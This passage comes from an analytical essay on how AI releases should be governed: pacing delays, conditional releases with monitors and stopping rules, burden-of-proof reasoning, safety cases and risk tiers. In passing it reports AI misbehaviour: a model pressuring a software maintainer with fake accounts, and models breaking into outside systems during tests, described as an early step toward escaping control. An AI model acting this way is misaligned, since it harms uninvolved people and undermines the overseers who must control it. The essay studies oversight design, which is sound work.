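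Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposes a law. Government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release or training run that poses an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether.

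Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait of six weeks, along with two other delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, explains that the wait applies to the initial training of the next generation and that the pause in releases is separate.

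| Condition | Who enforces it | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved organisations may use Mythos | Anthropic | No fixed date |
| OpenAI's models must pass a review before staff use and before release | OpenAI | When the model passes |
| No general release of new frontier models until safeguards against misuse improve | Anthropic | When Anthropic considers them good enough |
| No initial training of the next generation before January 2027 | Anthropic | In January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety |
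| No use of a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days | Anthropic | After 14 days |
| The same for 60 to 90 days (proposed) | A government agency | After the period, unless the agency extends it |

In every arrangement now in force, the company that wants to lift the restriction also decides when to lift it. The pause in releases comes closest to medical practice because it ends when the safeguards meet a standard. It would be stronger if Anthropic published that standard in advance, so that outsiders could check whether it had been met.

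Amodei's critics think the waits are too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and 14-day waits by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would delay automation by only two or three days because other research continues. These estimates are medians from a simulation with wide uncertainty. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day waits more harshly. If six more generations of models follow once AI begins improving itself, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

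Both critics judge a wait mainly by how much it slows AI down, but its value also depends on what people learn in the meantime. Sixty to ninety days is long enough for outsiders to attack a model's safeguards repeatedly and for a developer to rerun its automated tests. The eight weeks of laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial of novices could just about fit, but not the recruitment and analysis as well. A wait of this length would therefore improve the evidence on safeguards more than the evidence on what a model can do without them. The proposed wait also covers only AI research, so it wouldn't by itself stop a company from selling the model to the public on the first day.

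### A sample decision

The draft below is for a hypothetical new model that can work as an agent and has safeguards like Fable's. No company or regulator has adopted it, and its numbers are open to argument. It assumes that a panel has rated the evidence as very low certainty but thinks the likely benefits justify a limited release.

| Part of the decision | Terms |
|---|---|
| Product | This version with the safeguards the panel reviewed. A new version, or looser safeguards, must first do no worse on the same tests. |
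| Users | For the first 90 days, 200 organisations that agree to monitoring and name a person responsible for their use. No public access. |
| Safeguards | Classifiers block help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. An automatic check confirms every hour that they are running. Agents can't make purchases, create accounts or change outside systems without a person's approval. |
| Measurement 1 | Ten outside teams each spend four weeks trying to get past the biology safeguards. |
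| Measurement 2 | A monitor checks six million agent tasks in which serious harm was possible. Testers plant fake incidents to confirm that it catches at least half. |
| Stopping rule | The developer suspends access within 24 hours if an agent causes serious harm, if any team finds a reliable way past the biology safeguards, or if the classifiers are off for more than an hour. |
| Review date | Day 90. Permission ends that day unless the enforcer renews it or allows general release, which would have its own expiry date. |
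| Enforcer | A government agency that can inspect the records, suspend access and impose fines. |

The figure of six million tasks comes from the threshold of one serious harm per million. If the model caused serious harm at exactly that rate, six million tasks would produce six serious harms on average, and a monitor that caught half of them would find three. The chance that it found none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the model's rate of serious harm was below the threshold, at least for these users. Each organisation would have to supply about 330 such tasks a day.

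The rule would sometimes stop a safe model. If the true rate were one serious harm in 10 million tasks, a tenth of the maximum allowed, there would still be a 26% chance of detecting at least one serious harm over six million tasks. At one in 100 million, the chance would be 3%. A false alarm would cost the developer weeks of sales while investigators worked out what had happened. That loss seems acceptable at this stage because the alternative is to wait for a second harm.

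The biology test is weaker. Even if all ten teams failed, another equally skilled team could still have up to a 26% chance of success, because at that rate all ten would fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testing more teams would help, but experts with the right skills are scarce. A breach of the safeguards is enough to trigger the stopping rule, because nobody should wait for an attack to learn that the safeguards have failed.

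Developers replace models so quickly that a version could be gone before its 90-day review. The draft's first row therefore applies the same permission and review date to a successor that passes the same tests. WHO's recommendation on TB software similarly covers new products that perform no worse than the old ones.

After 90 days the enforcer would still know little about how the public would use the model. The 200 organisations have reputations to protect and have agreed to monitoring, so their record is only indirect evidence about anonymous users, some of whom would try to cause harm. General release would need a second stage, perhaps starting with a random sample of the public. People not yet in the sample could be a comparison group, as the late clusters were in the malaria pilots. This comparison would work for outcomes such as fraud against users, but it couldn't isolate the effect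 of an attack with victims in both groups.

### When a release can't be undone

The sample decision depends on the developer's ability to switch the model off. The developer loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. People can then copy the weights, run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards with further training. The developer can publish a warning or a better version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

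A panel can't make the decision to publish such a model provisional, so a stopping rule can apply only before publication. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers on terms like those above, but that record would mostly cover the model with safeguards, and publication would also make a version without them available. The panel would need to assess that version and assume that somebody will misuse it. Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers study the model freely and means users don't depend on one company. For a weaker model, these benefits may well outweigh the risk.

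A conditional release should include security requirements, because limiting Mythos to approved organisations protects nobody from a thief who has the weights. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publishing them, without the benefits. Amodei gives better protection of the weights as one reason for the training delay.

Suspending a model, even one on the developer's own servers, prevents further harm but can't recover stolen data or make a user forget instructions. Suspension also becomes more disruptive as hospitals, banks and software companies come to depend on the model, and they may press the enforcer to leave it running. This is another reason to impose the strictest conditions early, when few people would lose anything.

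### When nobody enforces the conditions

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a voluntary condition can lapse. In an earlier version, the company committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In the third version, Anthropic separates what the whole industry should do from what it plans to do alone, and attributes the change to "a collective action problem". A company that accepts an expensive condition alone can lose customers to rivals, and the risk from the rivals' models remains.

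That argument has some force. Constantin quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial sacrifice. But every company can make the same argument, and a condition that each may drop if the others don't adopt it gives the public little protection. The argument mainly supports having an enforcer that can bind all of them.

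Conditions can also lapse without anyone noticing, as when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for eleven months. The hourly check in the sample decision would have caught that lapse within a day.

The two leading American companies want different things from government. CyberScoop reports that Amodei suggested legislation could empower a federal centre for AI standards to decide when a pause is warranted. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI should become, but *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that their essay includes no government role or means of enforcement. Amodei's version is better on this point, and he also wants a defined procedure for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of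 measuring AI risk is still so poor. An evidence profile would at least let the developer and the public see and dispute those judgements, though it wouldn't remove them.

Conditions need an enforcer with legal power, but that power isn't enough. The FDA had it over Makena throughout the four years between the failed trial and the drug's withdrawal. If permission had expired automatically, the company would have had to justify each further month of sales. Frontier models change several times a year, so many versions would be replaced before a four-year dispute ended.

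### When the people harmed never chose to use it

A conditional medical recommendation leaves the choice to an informed patient, who will experience most of the benefits and harms and can decide how much uncertainty to accept. Users of a frontier model can make that choice only for themselves. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured with fake accounts had not agreed to be involved. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm would fall on patients who had not agreed to the risk. The consent of a well-informed user, or even of all 200 organisations in the sample decision, can't justify imposing a risk on these people.

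Legal liability is one answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them. Mowshowitz agrees, but argues that liability isn't enough on its own. A victim may not be able to find out which model an attacker used, let alone prove that its developer was careless. And compensation can't make up for thousands of deaths as it can for a hacked business's losses.

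Conditions can also protect outsiders, the people who don't use the system but could be harmed by it. The stopping rule in the sample decision counts serious harm to anyone, and a fuller version would require the developer to tell affected outsiders promptly. An enforcer that answers to voters also gives the public some say in which risks a company may impose on them. This is more like a government deciding on a vaccination programme or a power station than a doctor advising a patient. But an American agency would answer only to Americans, so people in other countries could bear the same risks without any say.

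## Rare, irreversible harm and the burden of proof

A certainty rating records how much a panel knows, but it doesn't determine what to do when the panel knows very little. Because the people a frontier model might harm can't each choose for themselves, somebody has to decide what happens if nobody can show whether the model is safe or dangerous.

### A simple model of release

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit *B*, and that it also adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe that would cause a loss *L*. On average, release does more good than harm if

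*B* > *p* × *L*

or, put another way, if *p* is smaller than *B* ÷ *L*.

To compare benefits and harms in the same unit, this hypothetical example counts both in lives. Releasing an AI system would bring benefits, such as faster medical research, worth 1,000 lives, but a catastrophe would kill a million people. Release breaks even if the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is 1 in 1,000. Experts have read every test result and can say only that *p* is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, a thousandfold range.

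| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Benefit minus expected deaths | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | +990 | Release |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | +900 | Release |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Either |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | −9,000 | Refuse |

A panel would rate this evidence as low or very low certainty whichever row was true, and the rating would be fair even though one row could make release the clear choice and another refusal. The influenza panel also had very low certainty, but its trials had put a rough limit on the harm, at about 16 extra cases of kidney failure per 1,000 patients. Trials cannot put a similar limit on a catastrophe that has never happened.

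The decision depends on how the best guess is chosen. The middle of the range, counting in tenfold steps, is about 1 in 3,200, which implies 316 expected deaths and favours release. But if the four probabilities in the table are equally likely, their average is about 1 in 360, which implies 2,778 expected deaths and favours refusal. The formula calls for the average, which depends mostly on the weight given to the highest probability, and no experiment can show which weights are correct. Someone who gave the four probabilities weights of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from lowest to highest, would expect 685 deaths and release the model.

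The formula is also easy to abuse, because anyone who is free to choose *L* can use it to reject almost any technology. If the imagined catastrophe kills a billion people instead of a million, release breaks even at a risk of one in a million, and no test of a single model could show that its risk is below that.

### The value of waiting

The formula treats release as a choice between now and never. If a developer can learn more by waiting, releasing now can be a mistake even when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*.

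Suppose the model in the example is probably safe, with a *p* of 1 in 100,000, but has a 5% chance of being dangerous, with a *p* of 1 in 100. A three-month study would reveal which it is, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, or 100 lives. The table gives the expected gain in lives for four choices.

| Choice | If safe (95%) | If dangerous (5%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | +990 | −9,000 | +490 |
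| Release now, and withdraw after three months if dangerous | +990 | −900 | +895 |
| Study first, then release only if safe | +890 | 0 | +845 |
| Wait three months, learn nothing, then release | +890 | −9,100 | +390 |

Releasing now passes the first test, since it gains 490 lives on average. Studying the model first gains 355 more, because the developer avoids the one terrible outcome. Waiting would remain better unless the delay lost nearly half the benefit. Even if the study detected a dangerous model only half the time, with no false alarms, waiting would gain 618 lives on average, compared with 490 for releasing now.

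Economists call this gain the option value of waiting. It depends on whether better evidence is coming and whether anyone can undo a mistake, and a certainty rating covers neither. The second row applies if three months of use would reveal the danger as reliably as the study and only a tenth of the risk falls in those months. Releasing at once is then slightly better than waiting. That row may fit a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but a model with published weights belongs in the first row.

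Delay can also do permanent harm, as it probably did with the malaria vaccine. In the example, the harm from waiting includes deaths caused by delay, so the irreversibility of a catastrophe doesn't automatically justify waiting. If nobody learns anything during the wait, it only adds to the harm.

### How much proof to ask for

Politicians and researchers disagree about how strong the evidence of danger must be before a government acts. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, writing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a California approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science".

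The message is less opposed to precaution than that phrase suggests. Newsom agreed that the state can't afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and objected mainly to the bill's target. He argued that because the bill selected models by cost and computing power, it would have imposed strict rules on harmless uses of a large model and missed a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis, and said in a California State Senate press release that the companies themselves acknowledge the risks are real and growing quickly.

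Other critics do want proof of danger first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them and argues against them. The investor Martin Casado wants no new kind of regulation until researchers understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, think estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them.

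*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists, argues more broadly against speculation. Its author complains that many forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on stories, or on models whose inputs are guesses, and that a story with a different ending would be just as easy to write. Forecasters also treat progress on one kind of task as evidence about very different tasks, which GRADE raters would call indirectness. The author accepts cheap preparations as part of a country's general emergency planning, but calls existential risk from AI "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence".

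The complaint about stories is fair, since it is easy to make *L* enormous with a vivid story. But the demand for extraordinary evidence doesn't settle what to do until it arrives. One commenter replies that sticking with the status quo is also a decision. A rule of changing nothing until the evidence is strong would block new models as well as new regulation, because the status quo includes neither, and the critics don't seem to want that. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can estimate *p* also applies to claims that *p* is low enough.

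Casper and colleagues argue that a high bar for evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks, because some harms are much harder to study than others. Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot insults people, but they struggle to measure its effect on a society. Unprecedented harms have no record to study. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch, and engineers took false comfort from that record. By the rule for clean tests, nine successes in a row were compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

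Waiting for proof of danger can also keep that proof from appearing. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Unless a law requires such records, a company can avoid creating this liability by not looking for danger, and then truthfully say it has no evidence. This is the strongest part of the paper because it identifies a specific mechanism and a remedy.

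Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco is weaker. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and they compare this with similar statements about AI. But the US surgeon general had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry was disputing evidence that existed, whereas the evidence about an AI catastrophe is thin.

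The remedy is to separate substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how the developer works. Process rules might require it to register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that would produce evidence. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the US and UK one each. They see ignorance as a reason to adopt process rules quickly, but concede that it can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive ones. An order to block a model's release is substantive, so their argument supports gathering evidence about the model much more than blocking its release.

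After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. But physicists can predict an explosion from well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a new AI model will do. Simulations and historical comparisons deserve some weight in a decision about AI, though less than the nuclear example suggests.

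Bommasani and colleagues also discuss what the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities. The forum post objects that phrases such as "impending risk" assume what the evidence has yet to show. The wording is somewhat loaded, but governments can make either error, and the dilemma doesn't imply that one is always worse.

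The academics' answer is close to that of Casper and colleagues: more public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents. The agreement is notable because Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article on evidence-based policy, led by Bommasani, for failing to disclose five authors' ties to technology companies. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, co-led the California report.

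### Whether GRADE's exception is enough

GRADE discourages strong recommendations when the evidence is uncertain, but one of its five exceptions allows a strong recommendation against a treatment that might cause a catastrophe. If that rule covers frontier models, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to deploy them, as it already does in medicine for such treatments.

Under the looser current wording, many frontier models would probably qualify. A biological attack would be catastrophic, and expert tests and laboratory trials provide some evidence, though poor, on whether a model would help an attacker. The case is weaker for a model escaping human control. Models have broken into real systems during tests, which is evidence for an early step towards that disaster, but the later steps are largely conjecture.

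The 2013 wording also requires the benefits to be modest, and a frontier model fits that condition poorly. The model's benefits may be very large and are even harder to estimate than its risks. A panel that used the exception to refuse release altogether would be ignoring this condition, which keeps the rule from forbidding everything.

The fit improves if the panel compares a model that has biology safeguards with the same model without them, rather than comparing release with no release. Most users lose little from the safeguards beyond answers to some legitimate questions. Removing them would therefore bring a modest benefit and risk catastrophic harm, so a panel could strongly recommend against an unguarded release even under the stricter wording. The same reasoning could apply to a short delay if the new model is only slightly more useful than the one already on sale.

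Even so, the exception doesn't depend on *p*. It applies equally to a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 100 and one with a probability of 1 in a billion, as long as someone can cite some evidence for each. A panel that borrowed it for AI should at least require a description of how the model could lead to the harm, with evidence for the main steps, and check whether the precaution is worthwhile across a range of probabilities.

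### Two precautionary decisions

In 2025 two companies adopted biology safeguards without having shown that their models needed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. Its policy called for these protections once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction.

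According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 could do this. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the protections, which included classifiers aimed at biological weapons, rewards for people who reported ways past them, and limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Those limits make it harder to steal the large file of model weights unnoticed.

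Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the policy's higher standard applied if a model reached the threshold or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. This default put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to leave the protections off. Such a default is especially useful near a threshold, where Anthropic found that testing takes longest.

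OpenAI made a similar choice in July for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies the agent as "High" capability in biology, although OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions, but it correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's older o3 model averaged 1.5.

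Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI was cautious because its previous models were already close to the threshold and because several small improvements could add up to a dangerous one.

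Both companies still released their models, so these were decisions about safeguards, which need much less evidence than a refusal. Suppose that safeguards would remove 80% of the risk in the earlier example and cost the equivalent of 20 lives by obstructing useful research. They are worthwhile if

0.8 × *p* × 1,000,000 > 20

which means a *p* above 1 in 40,000. Most of the experts' range is above that figure. Someone who has no idea whether release is wise can therefore be fairly confident that safeguards are. In a social media post quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote that releasing the agent without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", while admitting that the company couldn't say for sure that it was dangerous.

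It remains unclear whether either model needed the safeguards. Hong and colleagues' trial of novices, which used the leading models of that summer, was too small to settle the question. But Anthropic also acted early to practise using the safeguards before they became necessary. That was probably wise, since by September 2026 the company accepted that a later model could meaningfully help someone make a known weapon.

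NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI used the same classification for its next major model, according to its *GPT-5* system card. A forum post, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI's security standard for "High" models was too vague for outsiders to check whether the company met it. Another, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused Anthropic of weakening earlier promises before the launch. These objections show that a default is worth little to the public if the company can define, interpret and change it alone, though they don't show that the precautions were mistaken.

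### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When a safety case is required, the developer must persuade a reviewer before releasing the system, so thin evidence counts against release.

The developer begins with a main claim, for example that the public can't get dangerous help with biological weapons from a certain product. It then divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. These might be that the classifiers block dangerous requests, that they are always running, that nobody can steal the weights, and that organisations with special access won't misuse it.

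Reviewers then have to judge their confidence in the whole argument, which can be much lower than their confidence in any part. If they are 95% sure of each of the four claims, and their doubts are independent, they should be about 81% sure (0.95⁴) that all four are true. To be 99.9% sure of all four without assuming independence, they would have to be 99.975% sure of each. If a claim were false, the main claim would no longer have the support the developer said it had, though this wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe.

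A missing claim is harder to deal with. Before Anthropic found that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for some contractors, a safety case could have included excellent evidence that the classifiers worked but nothing about whether they were on. Multiplying confidence in the listed claims can't reveal a missing one. Reviewers have to look for it, preferably with help from people whose job is to find flaws in the argument.

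Srivastava and Sah propose a general rule for this kind of judgement. A decision-maker should act only if confidence that the action is justified exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be set beforehand and be higher when mistakes are worse. They allow several ways of calculating confidence, including probabilities and structured expert judgement, but want an independent person to be able to reconstruct the calculation. They also want confidence to be calibrated where possible, so that about 95% of claims held with 95% confidence turn out to be true. Calibration is mostly impossible to check for catastrophes because there are too few cases.

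The result of their rule also depends on which action someone tests. Confidence that release is justified and confidence that a ban is justified might both fall below their thresholds, in which case Srivastava and Sah suggest deferring the decision or adding safeguards. Deferring keeps an unreleased model off the market, but it leaves the risk in place if the model is already in use. A safety case avoids this ambiguity only if a rule requires the system to stop when its case fails.

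In 2026 OpenAI adopted safety cases as a goal for training its models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It was still working on a framework to codify its practices. Starting with training makes sense because a model can cause harm inside the company's systems long before the public sees it.

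Unlike a certainty rating, a safety case sets a definite claim to prove and, under the right rule, a consequence for failing to prove it. But the developer writes it to win approval and usually addresses only safety. A GRADE profile covers benefits as well as harms, and its raters must consider the same five reasons for doubt every time. Reviewers of a safety case could use those reasons to rate the evidence for each claim. For instance, if the classifiers passed tests on last year's attacks, the reviewers would lower the rating for indirectness, however well the claim fitted the argument.

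### Tiers fixed in advance

Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's "High" are both risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes these as categories that specify in advance which protections apply at each level of risk. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a "High" model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development.

Tiers specify a response, which a certainty rating does not, and a company must commit to that response before it has a finished model to sell. Someone must still decide which tier a model belongs in. Caputo and colleagues would prefer to sort models by the probability and severity of harm, as the nuclear industry does. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They acknowledge that for some AI risks such estimates have "unacceptably large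 error bars", and in those cases they suggest sorting by scenarios or, failing that, by what the model can do.

They would also add a safety buffer that grows with the measurement's uncertainty. In the earlier example, the experts' range extends about 30-fold on either side of its middle. If the cutoff were 1 in 1,000, a buffer that wide would put a model in the higher tier unless its central estimate was below about 1 in 32,000. Better evidence would narrow the range and shrink the buffer, which gives the developer a reason to pay for research. Probably the best way to connect a certainty rating to a decision is to have it set the size of the buffer, so a panel could require a wide one for evidence rated very low and a narrower one for evidence rated moderate.

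Tiers can also become outdated. OpenAI rewrote its framework in August 2026 after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach "Critical", the top tier, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

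Some revision was reasonable, since the company had learned that its containment was too weak. A good rule would let a developer tighten its tiers immediately but require outside approval and a public explanation before it loosened them. Otherwise, the developer could avoid a commitment when it became burdensome.

Tiers also tend to leave out benefits, which Caputo and colleagues accept for now because nobody can yet compare benefits and harms well. The omission matters a lot if a high tier means withholding a model that could save lives, and less if it means adding a safeguard that most users never notice. Putting benefits and harms in one table, as GRADE does, would at least show what benefits would be lost under a stricter tier.

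No certainty rating, safety case or tier can determine how much risk is acceptable. In the example, the break-even point was 1 in 1,000 only because the benefits were worth 1,000 lives and the catastrophe would kill a million people. Someone who gives extra weight to avoiding disasters would choose a lower figure. Caputo and colleagues think the public and governments should make this choice, while companies contribute their technical knowledge. They warn that companies will face the strongest competitive pressure to cut corners on the most capable systems, which also pose the greatest risk.
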